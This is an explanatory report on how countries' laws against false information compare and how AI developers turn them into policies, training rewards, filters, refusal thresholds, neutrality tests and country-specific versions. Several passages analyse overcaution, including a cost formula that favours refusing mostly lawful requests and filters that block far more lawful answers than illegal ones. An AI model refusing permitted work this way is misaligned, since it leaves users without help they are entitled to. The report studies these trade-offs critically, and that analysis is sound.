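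The word "solely" should make the offence hard to prove, since few people spread a story for only one reason. But the first journalist jailed under the article, Sinan Aygül, had retracted his story. He reported in December 2022 that police officers and soldiers had allegedly abused a teenage girl, then withdrew the report and apologised after officials denied it. A court still sentenced him to ten months, though his retraction makes it seem unlikely that he meant to cause panic. Turkey also restricts speech under other laws. When a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's answers in 2025, it relied mainly on laws against insults, which can apply whether or not a statement is false.

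Russia's Article 207.3, adopted in March 2022 days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, makes it a crime to publicly spread "knowingly false information" about the country's armed forces "under the guise of reliable reports". Later amendments extended it to false information about other state bodies working abroad and volunteer units. The maximum prison sentence is five years for the basic offence, ten if, for example, the court finds a motive of hatred, and fifteen if the consequences are grave.

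In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a YouTube broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha. Prosecutors cited the Defence Ministry's denials as proof that his account was false, and said he knew it was false because he had heard the official version and rejected it. Yashin's account was well supported by evidence. He left Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

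The British and Russian offences both require knowledge of falsity, yet a Russian who repeats what United Nations investigators found in Bucha risks prison, while a Briton who sincerely repeats a wild rumour does not. The difference comes from whose account the court accepts as true. Meese and Tan note that in 2017 Russia had already empowered its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, to decide whether important public information was false and to make news aggregators stop carrying it. A developer who wanted a chatbot to be safe under Article 207.3 would have to make it follow the ministry's account, because improving its accuracy would not make it safe.

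### Platform and election rules in Brazil, South Korea and India

Brazil's Supreme Court expanded platforms' liability for users' posts in June 2025. Under a 2014 law, a platform was generally liable only if it disobeyed a court order to remove a post. The court held, by eight votes to three, that this rule did not protect people's rights enough. Platforms can now be liable if they ignore a private notice about unlawful content, though claims about honour, such as defamation, still require a court order. They must also act on their own initiative against a list of serious offences, which includes attacks on democracy, terrorism and child sexual abuse but not ordinary misinformation.

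Under the ruling, a platform is presumed liable for unlawful content in paid adverts and in an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)". The court did not define "chatbot", but in context it probably means automated accounts that spread posts, not an assistant that answers one person's questions.

Brazil's electoral court, which writes binding rules for campaigns, has been more specific. Its 2024 rules prohibit campaign material fabricated or manipulated to spread "notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts" capable of damaging an election. They also ban deepfakes of candidates, even with the candidate's consent, and campaign chatbots that pretend to be the candidate. In March 2026, for that October's general election, the court also barred AI providers from recommending candidates, even to users who ask. That rule applies directly to a chatbot's answers, but it restricts opinions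 rather than false claims. A developer could comply by adding a line to the system prompt for Brazilian users.

In December 2025, South Korea's National Assembly amended its main internet law to cover "false and manipulated information", with effect from July 2026. The term means content that is wholly or partly false, or altered so that people will mistake it for fact. The amendment applies to people who distribute such content knowing what it is and intending to cause harm or make an improper gain. Courts can make news outlets and large online channels pay up to five times the victim's loss. A regulator can fine offenders up to 1 billion won (about $700,000) for repeatedly spreading material that a court has already found to be false.

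Journalists' groups objected that powerful people would use the threat of multiplied damages to discourage reporting. A court must make a finding before a fine is imposed, which at least keeps the first decision away from the regulator. A separate election law bans all deepfake campaign material in the 90 days before a vote.

A 2023 amendment to India's internet rules required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting anything about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that left such posts up risked losing their legal protection from liability for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations sued. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024, and a third, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie against the government that September. He found the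 terms "fake", "false" and "misleading" too vague, and ruled that the state could not judge the truth of claims about itself. Singapore's courts have accepted a similar system, in which ministers decide what is false, subject to appeal.

India's newer rules apply regardless of whether content is true. Since February 2026, platforms have had to ensure that realistic synthetic audio, images and video are labelled, and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official or court order. The labelling rule does not cover plain text, which is most of what a chatbot produces. In a March 2024 advisory, the government told companies to get its permission before offering unreliable AI models to the Indian public. That requirement would have affected chatbots more, but officials dropped it two weeks later.

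### Australia's withdrawn bill

Australia's 2024 bill on misinformation would have created no offence for ordinary users. It would have given the media regulator power to demand information from platforms, approve industry codes and, if those failed, set binding standards. Its definition of misinformation covered content that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm". The bill classed such content as disinformation if there were grounds to suspect an intention to deceive, or if it involved inauthentic behaviour such as fake accounts.

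This definition was worded more carefully than most of those above. It required serious harm of listed kinds, and it exempted satire, professional news, and reasonable academic, artistic, scientific and religious content. Critics objected that "contribute to" could cover a post that played a very small part in some larger harm, and that "reasonably verifiable" left open who would do the verifying. In practice, platforms would have done it, worried about fines of up to 5% of their turnover. Opponents also recalled claims about Covid-19 that experts first dismissed and later took seriously. Because of the news exemption, a platform might have had to suppress a reader's claim even though a columnist could make the same one.

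An earlier draft had also exempted material authorised by governments. Ministers removed that exemption, but it had already added to suspicion that the bill would protect official accounts. The conservative opposition called the bill censorship, while the Greens thought it did too little about the platforms' business model. The bill passed the lower house, but the government could not find a majority in the Senate and withdrew it in November 2024. A narrower definition might have won over some critics on the right, but it would have given the Greens even less reason to vote for the bill.

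### One false post under five definitions

Suppose someone posts: "Regulators have ordered Tarn Bank to close tomorrow. Get your money out tonight." Tarn Bank is imaginary, and in this example it is sound and has received no such order. The post reports a decision, and anyone can check whether regulators made it. "Tarn Bank won't last the week" would be a prediction, and several of these laws would probably not apply.

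The first writer heard the story from a cousin and believes it. The second made it up.

| Jurisdiction | The writer believes it | The writer knows it is false |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Not disinformation under the Commission's 2018 definition | Disinformation if meant to deceive the public or make money, and capable of public harm; illegal only under another law |
| China | Probably no offence, if "intentionally spreading rumours" requires knowledge | Usually five to ten days' detention; prison is possible under criminal law |
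| United States | No crime; the bank might sue if the writer was careless | Protected unless an exception such as fraud or defamation applies |
| Singapore | Correction order possible; a crime only if there was reason to believe the post was false | Correction order, and up to five years in prison |
| United Kingdom | No offence under section 179 | An offence only if the writer intended non-trivial psychological or physical harm |

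Of the five, only Singapore has a measure aimed directly at writers who believe the false claims they post. Its Ministry of Law gives a falsehood that causes huge losses for a bank as an example of a threat to the public interest. Australia's bill would have covered the post too, but it would have put the duty on the platform. One of the harms it listed was imminent damage to the economy, including confidence in the banking system.

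The second writer's motive matters more than the table shows. Suppose he had bet on the bank's share price falling and did not care whether depositors were frightened. Economic gain is enough for the EU definition. He has probably committed no offence under section 179, because losing money is not psychological or physical harm, though he would face trouble under British financial law. If he had wanted people to panic, section 179 would cover him.

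The EU's rules on market manipulation can apply to someone who spreads a false story about a listed company without knowing it is false, if they should have known. Some places also give banks special protection. In Texas, it is a crime to knowingly spread an untrue statement that is derogatory to a bank's financial condition. It is unclear whether that law would survive a challenge based on *Alvarez*, but a bank run is the sort of concrete harm that Justice Kennedy found missing when Alvarez lied about having a medal.

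### If a chatbot wrote the sentence

If both writers use exactly the same words to ask a chatbot to draft the post, the chatbot cannot tell them apart. In Britain, whether sending the post is a crime depends almost entirely on the difference between the two writers.

In most of these systems, the user is still the person mainly responsible. Under section 182 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it does not matter who created a message, so a user who sends a language model's text with the necessary intent commits the offence. The provider of the internet service used to send the message does not count as the sender. The offence also does not cover a foreign developer acting from abroad.

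Under Singapore's act, the draft may not be a statement of fact, because a reasonable person who had asked for it would not take it as news. It becomes one when the user posts it. The act also punishes people who accept payment for a service "knowing that the service is or will be used" to communicate falsehoods. That would apply more clearly to a company selling a fake-news generator than to one offering a general chatbot. In the EU, the draft would matter mainly as evidence of how easily people can misuse the service. OpenAI will have to assess that risk for ChatGPT to whatever extent the designation covers conversation. American law would give the developer little reason to refuse the request.

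China is the exception, because its 2023 measures treat the provider as the producer of the content. The provider is therefore responsible for a fake and harmful draft, whatever the user believed. A developer who wants one rule for every country will be tempted to follow China and refuse both writers, or at least to have the model check the claim first. Checking would help the first writer, who would learn that the bank is safe.

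The law treats mistakes differently. Suppose a customer asks whether Tarn Bank opens on Saturdays, and the chatbot answers that regulators are closing it tomorrow. Nobody knows that the answer is false or intends any harm, so neither section 179 nor the EU definition of disinformation applies. A pattern of such errors could still be a risk to assess under the DSA. In China the provider would have to stop the output and correct the model through further training. In the United States the bank could sue for defamation, but would face the obstacles that defeated Walters. Its chances might be better in Germany, because its complaint would be similar to the one in the Munich case. The claimants in that case were two publishers whom Google's AI summaries had wrongly linked to scams, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

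Singapore's act covers the chatbot's mistake most directly, though perhaps by accident. A statement counts as communicated once it is available to "one or more end-users in Singapore", so even a private answer to one customer counts. The act doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Its exemption for intermediaries covers services that give access to other people's material, so it probably doesn't cover a sentence the chatbot composed itself. A minister could therefore order the developer to correct the mistake.

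It is much less clear how the developer would obey. An order can require a notice beside every copy of the statement and every "substantially similar statement". A website owner can do this by editing a page, but a chatbot developer would need a filter that detects the claim in any wording and language and adds the notice, without adding it to answers that say the bank is open. The developer could appeal on the ground that compliance is technically impossible, and the court may suspend the order during the appeal if there is a plausible case for this. Most developers would probably find it easier to stop the chatbot from discussing the bank, which would also block ordinary questions such as whether it opens on Saturdays.

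## How developers turn legal and policy terms into training targets

A developer that wants its chatbot to refuse to write a false story about a bank has to decide this before any user asks for one. Post-training can't use a statute as written, because each answer needs a score. Somebody has to turn terms such as "knowingly" and "likely to cause harm" into questions that a rater or a second model can answer by reading a conversation, and few of the law's conditions keep their original form.

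### From a statute to an answer

Suppose the law against knowingly spreading false information about public health also requires the information to be likely to cause harm, and a court decides each case.

| Step | Intent | Harm | Who decides what is false | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The speaker must know the story is false | Must be likely | A court, afterwards | Public |
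| Policy clause | Often missing | Often reduced to a subject, such as health | The company | The clause is public, the reasons for it mostly are not |
| Labelling instructions | Counts only if the user reveals it | A rater's guess, if anything | Whichever sources the instructions name | Inferred, because developers rarely publish them |
| Example answers and grading model | Counts only if the user reveals it | May affect the grade | The grading model | Methods public in outline |
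| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Gone | The size of a reward or penalty | Nobody, since the score is already fixed | Methods public in outline |

Anthropic's usage policy contains a clause of this kind. It bars users from providing "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues", as quoted in *That Violates My Policies*, a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. A resident who used Claude to pass on the tap-water rumour in good faith would break this clause but not the statute.

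Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a statute inspired the clause. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that most developers publish little about whether national speech standards affect their training, so the link from law to policy is usually an inference, though a reasonable one. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a March 2026 post by OpenAI, lists legal staff among the people who comment on the company's behaviour policy.

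In the October 2025 version of that policy, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its model to refuse users who reveal an unlawful purpose, but otherwise to assume good intentions. It also told the model never to ask about a user's purpose to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI deals with scams and spam mainly through separate usage policies, because these abuses depend on "how content is used after it is generated". The model would therefore treat the two people who want a post about Tarn Bank closing the same way unless the liar revealed his intent. OpenAI could still act against his account later.

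Labelling instructions have to be more concrete than a policy clause. To give an invented example, a rater might have to answer the question "Does this text present as fact a health claim that the national health agency rejects?" Any workable version of the question needs a source to check claims against, and that source then determines what counts as true. If the source is a water company that is slow to admit a leak, raters will mark a correct warning about the leak as false.

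OpenAI's Model Spec includes short pairs of answers, one that complies with a rule and one that violates it. OpenAI says these usually concern hard requests near the boundary. Grading models then extend such judgments to far more answers than people could read. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, a model writes answers while given the relevant policy text, and a grading model that also has the text picks the good ones. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on those answers with the policy text removed, so that it learns to recall the rule unprompted. The grading model then supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's earlier method, constitutional AI, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles.

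The reward used to update a model's weights is a number, which doesn't show whether a low score came from a French election law or a fear of bad press. Training can also teach the wrong lesson. OpenAI warns that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model penalized for false claims about contaminated water might learn to avoid the whole subject.

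If a resident asks the finished model for an urgent warning about the tap water, it might decline, reply that the water company has reported no problem, or draft one that calls the contamination unconfirmed. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training that favours such partial help. It rewards the most useful answer that stays within the safety rules, instead of sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse.

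### What eight developers forbid

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the terms and usage policies of eight developers in May and June 2025. They checked whether each company defined disinformation and whether it named the harm that justified a ban. The last column of the table lists any broader standard that applies to the company's rules.

| Developer | Definition | Harm or interest named | Broader standard |
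|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | None | Free expression, subject to applicable law |
| Anthropic | The most detailed | Elections and civic processes, for some content | Human rights law |
| Google | Broad | Health, for some content | Human rights law |
| Meta | None | None | Human rights law |
| xAI | No disinformation rule | Not applicable | Free expression |
| Mistral | Broad | Elections and health, for some content | None stated |
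| Alibaba | None | None | China's content rules |
| DeepSeek | Broad | None | China's content rules |

None of the seven companies with a disinformation rule passed both checks, because even those that mentioned elections or health linked only part of what they banned to them. Three of the companies had nevertheless committed to human rights law, which requires a restriction to be precise and to protect a listed interest.

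This is a demanding test for a company. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that it is unclear how the Covenant's standards apply to private conversations. A vague clause in a usage policy can't send anyone to prison, but it leaves the real definition to the labelling instructions, which the public can't read.

The companies treat intent differently. Google's policy on generative AI covers misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices if the purpose is to deceive. Meta's licence for Llama 4 lists disinformation under intentional deception. Three of Anthropic's six items mention a purpose, such as targeting a particular group or misleading others about where content came from. Its health clause doesn't mention a purpose, so it would cover an honest mistake.

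xAI asks users only not to mislead people about the "nature and source" of what Grok produces, which concerns where a text came from and not whether it is true. Its approach to contested facts is more visible in Grok's system prompts, which it publishes. In July 2025 one line told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X.

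Anthropic has narrowed its election rules. It used to forbid campaign and lobbying material in general. Since September 2025 it has forbidden uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. The rules now allow an ordinary speech for a candidate, as do nearly all the laws on false information described so far.

Anthropic treats the constitution it published in January 2026 as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The constitution favours balanced information and neutral wording on contested political questions, but it also calls for Claude to say plainly what the evidence clearly shows. The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though with plenty of examples. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for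 Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or company policy.

### OpenAI's rules on politics and contested facts

Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should favour the position with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On a moral question such as euthanasia, it should describe the main views without taking a side, unless the question concerns a fundamental violation of human rights, such as slavery or genocide. In that case it should clearly state that the practice is wrong.

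Users can override these defaults. Honesty is also a default, so someone writing satire may ask for made-up government statistics and get them. Under a statute on false information, a user's request would not normally be an excuse, although many such statutes exempt satire. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to stop people from passing off such material as real.

Under OpenAI's strictest political rule, the model must not write material designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, even if everything in it is true. Neither users nor outside developers can switch this rule off. One of the Spec's examples is a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The model should refuse to write it, but may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. The rule is closer to the EU code of practice on manipulation than to any law on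 false news, and American law does not require it.

Another rule is that no topic is off limits merely because it is controversial. The Spec illustrates this with a question about Tiananmen Square and marks two answers as violations. One changes the subject, and the other describes the square's monuments and parades but omits the killings of 1989. An answer like the second might satisfy an assessor using China's question banks.

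OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, that should help the model in situations its instructions don't cover. Objectivity remained one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but only explicitly. The model should not guess from a user's apparent politics which answer they would like.

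The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users basically unchanged. However, the stated purpose of the highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws and less on preventing physical harm. Since those laws differ by country, the same document can produce different behaviour in different places, though OpenAI has promised to be open about changes it makes for legal reasons.

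Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If this is right, it is a weakness, because the examples turn a general value into something a grader can apply. A smaller update may do more about misinformation. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified on 18 August how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, the question "How long will the tap water stay contaminated?" assumes that the water is contaminated. If that is only a rumour, a model that answers with a number of days confirms it.

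### Which falsehoods a filter looks for

A filter model needs a list of categories, and some developers publish theirs. Meta's Llama Guard labels a user's request or a model's answer as safe or as belonging to a numbered category of harm. Meta left defamation and elections out of the second version, released in April 2024. It explained that judging them requires up-to-date facts and a way to determine whether a statement is true, and a classifier working only from the text has neither. Three months later, Meta added both categories in the third version but warned that sensitive services would need a more complex system.

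Llama Guard 3 defines defamation as a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. Limiting the definition to living people is a legal choice, since nobody can defame the dead under American law, while slandering a dead war hero can be a crime in China. The definition also omits whether the speaker was at fault, the issue that decided *Walters v. OpenAI*.

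The elections category covers wrong information about how an election works, including the time, place and manner of voting, but not lies about candidates. American courts have suggested a similar distinction, except that the filter does not require intent. Meta did not necessarily copy the law, since it took most of its categories from MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, published in 2025, has a category called "politically sensitive topics". Despite its broad name, it covers only deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. On paper, Alibaba's filter requires more than Meta's because it includes both intent and harm, but a classifier can rarely detect either from the text. It also learns from labelled examples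 which claims about history are false. If the people who chose the labels followed official Chinese accounts, it could classify an accurate description of June 1989 as a fabrication. Readers can't tell from the published definition whether they did.

OpenAI's moderation classifier has categories for hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit advice, but none for false information. This choice suits a country where most false speech is legal. An operator in Singapore or Turkey who relied on the classifier would get no warning about false statements, which are the kind most likely to cause trouble with the authorities there.

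### How sure a model must be before it refuses

A filter usually produces a probability, so someone has to choose the level at which the service blocks an answer. Let p be the chance that an answer would break the rule, H the cost of a violation and R the cost of a wrongful refusal. Answering has an expected cost of p × H. Refusing costs R only if the answer would have been allowed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × R. Refusing is cheaper when

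p × H > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (H + R).

The numbers below are illustrative. If a violation is treated as 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (H = 19, R = 1), the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the two are treated as equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Suppose that 100 people ask for a post warning that the tap water is contaminated. Of these, 70 have the facts wrong, and 20 of the 70 know it. Under the law that requires knowledge, p is 20%. If H = 19 and R = 1, the expected penalty is 3.8 for writing the post and 0.8 for refusing, so the model should refuse, even though 80 of the 100 users made lawful requests. If H = R = 1, the expected penalty for writing it falls to 0.2, so the model should help. The two expected penalties are equal when the penalty for a violation is four times the penalty for a wrongful refusal.

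Removing "knowingly" from the law raises p to 70%, so the model should refuse at either set of costs. A country can therefore make chatbots more cautious by changing the legal definition, which affects p, or the penalty, which affects H.

The model can also choose a response between these two. At H = 19 and p = 20%, describing the contamination as unconfirmed might reduce the draft's chance of a violation to 2% but make it less useful by 0.3. The expected loss would then be 0.02 × 19 + 0.3 = 0.68, slightly lower than for refusing.

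Developers don't publish values for H and R, and reinforcement learning sets the balance between them only implicitly, through the size of the rewards. There is some evidence about which developers consider R at all. According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had described efforts to reduce needless refusals, while Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not publicly explained how they weighed the harm of restricting speech. DeepSeek and Alibaba do have a legal reason to consider R, because the Chinese standard also limits wrongful refusals. Elsewhere the incentive is weaker, because an unhelpful answer mostly harms the user.

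The formula also assumes that p is accurate. For defamation, p is probably inaccurate, because a true report of a conviction and an invented one may read the same. A filter that can't check the facts will give both the same probability, and a low threshold will block both. ChatGPT's block on Brian Hood's name was a crude version of this.

### Measuring political even-handedness

Developers have also turned political neutrality into a score. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of six models. The company published the test in November 2025, as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025). Developers have a commercial reason to run such tests, since federal agencies may now ask vendors for the results.

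The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same task from opposite political positions, such as an essay in favour of each American party's health policy. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality. It separately records whether the tested model acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. Without counting refusals, the test would rate a model that declined every request as perfectly fair.

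Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considered the differences among the top four too small to matter. It also repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5, which agreed with the original grader more than 90% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. High agreement between models shows the measurement is consistent, but graders trained on much of the same text could share the same slant.

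OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to strongly partisan. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's political anger, expressing the model's own political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models stayed nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The company reported that GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than its predecessors, and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. That last figure makes bias on political questions look rarer than it is, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

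Results also depend heavily on the prompts. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, more than any other model.

The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that OpenAI never defines "bias". The five faults OpenAI lists are mostly about manner, such as giving opinions or echoing a user's anger, so a model could avoid all of them and still get the facts wrong. Anthropic's paired design has a similar gap, because two equally vague essays can score well on even-handedness.

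Someone has to choose which questions have two sides before either test can begin. Equal treatment makes sense for a dispute about the minimum wage, but on whether vaccines cause autism, it would reward a model for defending a false claim as thoroughly as a true one. OpenAI's Spec uses scientific evidence to separate the two kinds of question, which works well for vaccines but less well for a disputed border or a massacre that a government denies. In those cases, deciding what counts as contested means taking a political position, and no neutral test can settle it.

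Both companies also built their tests mainly around American politics. OpenAI found early signs that the same five faults appear in other regions, so the categories may carry over, but the scores may not. A model that treats Republicans and Democrats alike may still favour one side of an Indian election, and prompts about American parties wouldn't reveal this.

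## Changing answers by country

Even if a model treated every country's parties alike, its developer would have to obey different election laws. Brazil, for example, bars AI providers from recommending candidates, while the United States does not. A developer serving both countries can apply the stricter rule everywhere, which is cheap but imposes a Brazilian restriction on American users, or it can adapt its service to each country, which developers call localisation.

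### Four ways to follow a local law

| Method | What the user sees | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Country-specific system prompt | An ordinary answer, perhaps with a line about local law | Writing and testing the instruction |
| Filter applied by location | A stock message, or an answer that stops partway | A classifier for each law and language |
| Separately fine-tuned version | An ordinary answer, usually with no sign of the change | New training and tests for each country and each new model |
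| Withdrawal | A message that the service is unavailable | All revenue from the country |

A system prompt for Brazil might include the line "Do not recommend candidates in Brazilian elections." A user in São Paulo who asks whom to vote for would get a comparison of the candidates' programmes, and could still find out how to register. This method can follow a law closely because the model interprets the instruction in context, but it may do so inconsistently. If the user asks for the candidates ranked by how well they match her views, the model may provide the ranking, which effectively recommends a candidate.

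The service must also know where the user is, which it usually estimates from their network address. A Brazilian voter living in Lisbon would get the version for Portugal, and anyone can use a VPN to route their traffic through another country and appear to be there. When another company builds an app on the model, the model's developer may see only the location of that company's servers.

A filter has the same problem with location, but it works even when the model fails to follow its instructions. That makes it attractive where one violation could have serious consequences, as with Holocaust denial in Germany. But most questions on such a subject are lawful, so even an accurate filter can block more lawful answers than illegal ones. Suppose German users ask 100,000 questions about the Second World War, and 100 of them would lead to an illegal answer. If the filter catches 95 of those and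 wrongly blocks 1% of the other 99,900, it blocks 999 lawful answers, or about 91% of all the answers it blocks. Some of these answers would be for teachers and historians, even though German law exempts teaching and research.

Fine-tuning suits requirements that are hard to write as a rule, such as a preferred way of describing the government. The developer trains a separate copy of the model for each country on examples of the answers it wants. The effect can spread to other subjects, so a model trained to speak respectfully of one royal family might become reluctant to criticise any royal family. The developer also has to repeat the work for each new model. With 20 countries and four releases, it would have to train and test 80 versions a year.

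Withdrawing a service from a country is the only method that reliably prevents the official service from giving illegal answers there, but it also blocks all the lawful ones. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. People can get around a withdrawal by using a VPN or running a downloaded model on their own computers.

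### OpenAI's promises and the Estonian pilot

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, describes the company's approach to localisation. It explains that most countries can't build a leading model and want to adapt an existing one to their language, laws and culture. The only example it names is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students, which incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

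Estonia agreed in February 2025 to bring ChatGPT Edu, a version for education systems, to its secondary schools. Fintech Baltic reported that by May 2026 about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the new platform, and the rest were due to join that summer. Shah (2026), in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, adds that Estonia worked with both OpenAI and Google on its specialised chatbots. This kind of localisation is relatively uncontroversial, though a curriculum also includes a country's account of its own history.

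For consumer products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It also promised that when the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer will include a notice giving the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the information itself. Answers must also identify any additions the law requires.

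These promises are hard to keep together. If a country forbids any mention of deaths at a particular protest, an answer that gives the government's account and leaves out the deaths has a different balance of facts, even if it includes a notice that something is missing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses this with an exception that the February statement omits. Localisation may not override the Spec's stronger rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". Together, the two documents suggest that the balance of facts may change when a law requires it, but not when a government merely wants it to.

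The Spec encourages outside developers, and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer principles but doesn't require it, so a school or government version may not follow them. OpenAI says anyone can use the ordinary consumer ChatGPT instead, but this helps only people who suspect that the two versions differ.

The Spec gives the notice rule "system" authority, so users and outside developers can't switch it off, but OpenAI can. In March 2026, OpenAI pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. That pledge would rule out a hidden national slant in ChatGPT's system prompt, but it does not cover a version that another organisation runs.

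### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its promises, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE, adapted to the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42 is an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

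OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's use. A single unnamed source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That describes what the UAE wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to supply. The global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer.

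OpenAI planned to make the new version by post-training an existing model because training one from scratch would cost too much. Albergotti points out that the result would be somewhat unpredictable and users might find ways to remove its restrictions.

None of OpenAI's promises clearly rules out a political line of this kind. The notice rule covers omissions and additions that a law requires, and a government's preferred view of its foreign policy is not a legal requirement. The promise about the balance of facts covers consumer products, and a chatbot for officials probably isn't one. OpenAI's ban on using its models for manipulation applies to every deployment, but it doesn't specify when a government's viewpoint becomes manipulation. The slant could also reach people who never open the chatbot, if officials use it to draft public announcements or summarise the news for ministers.

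OpenAI's business in the UAE has since grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes four agreements signed on 2 November. In one project, OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Each assessment cites the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. The models run in data centres inside the UAE. A separate five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the partnership to early 2026.

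None of this confirms that the version Semafor described is in use. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* mentions neither a localised chatbot nor limits on content. A political line in a chatbot's answers would hardly matter when checking import paperwork, but it could matter a great deal in a history lesson. According to OpenAI, the UAE, Kazakhstan, Jordan and Estonia are in the first group of countries to receive its localised learning tools.

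### Do the promises survive in the new Model Spec?

Most of the 2025 Spec's rules on localisation probably still apply. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec left the "red-line principles", OpenAI's most general commitments, unchanged. In the 2025 version, these included the limit on localisation, with its legal exception, and a promise to be open when OpenAI adapts a model to local law.

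It is less certain that OpenAI still promises a notice in every affected answer. That promise was in a separate section on applicable laws, so OpenAI could have removed it even though the red lines remain. The notice matters because a company could otherwise meet a general promise of openness by publishing one web page about its policy in a country, which a user reading a shortened answer might never see.

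### Why a changed answer is harder to find than a blocked page

Search engines and social media companies have dealt with conflicting national laws for two decades. They often use geo-blocking, which hides a page or post in one country but not in others. Two people in different countries can confirm a block in a minute by opening the same address. Researchers can list and count blocked pages, and whoever wrote a missing post can notice and complain.

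A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the wording varies even when nobody has changed anything, so a researcher has to compare many answers to show that a country's version differs. Suppose a model normally omits a certain fact from 20% of its answers, but from 40% in one country. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 80 answers from each country. If the rate rises only to 25%, it takes about 1,100 from each. These figures are for a single question, and the researcher must first guess which question to ask.

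Notices would remove much of this difficulty, but their reliability depends on the method used to change the answer. Filter software can record which rule it applied and name that rule in the notice. A fine-tuned model has no record of the answer it would have given before fine-tuning, so it can only imitate the notices in its training examples.

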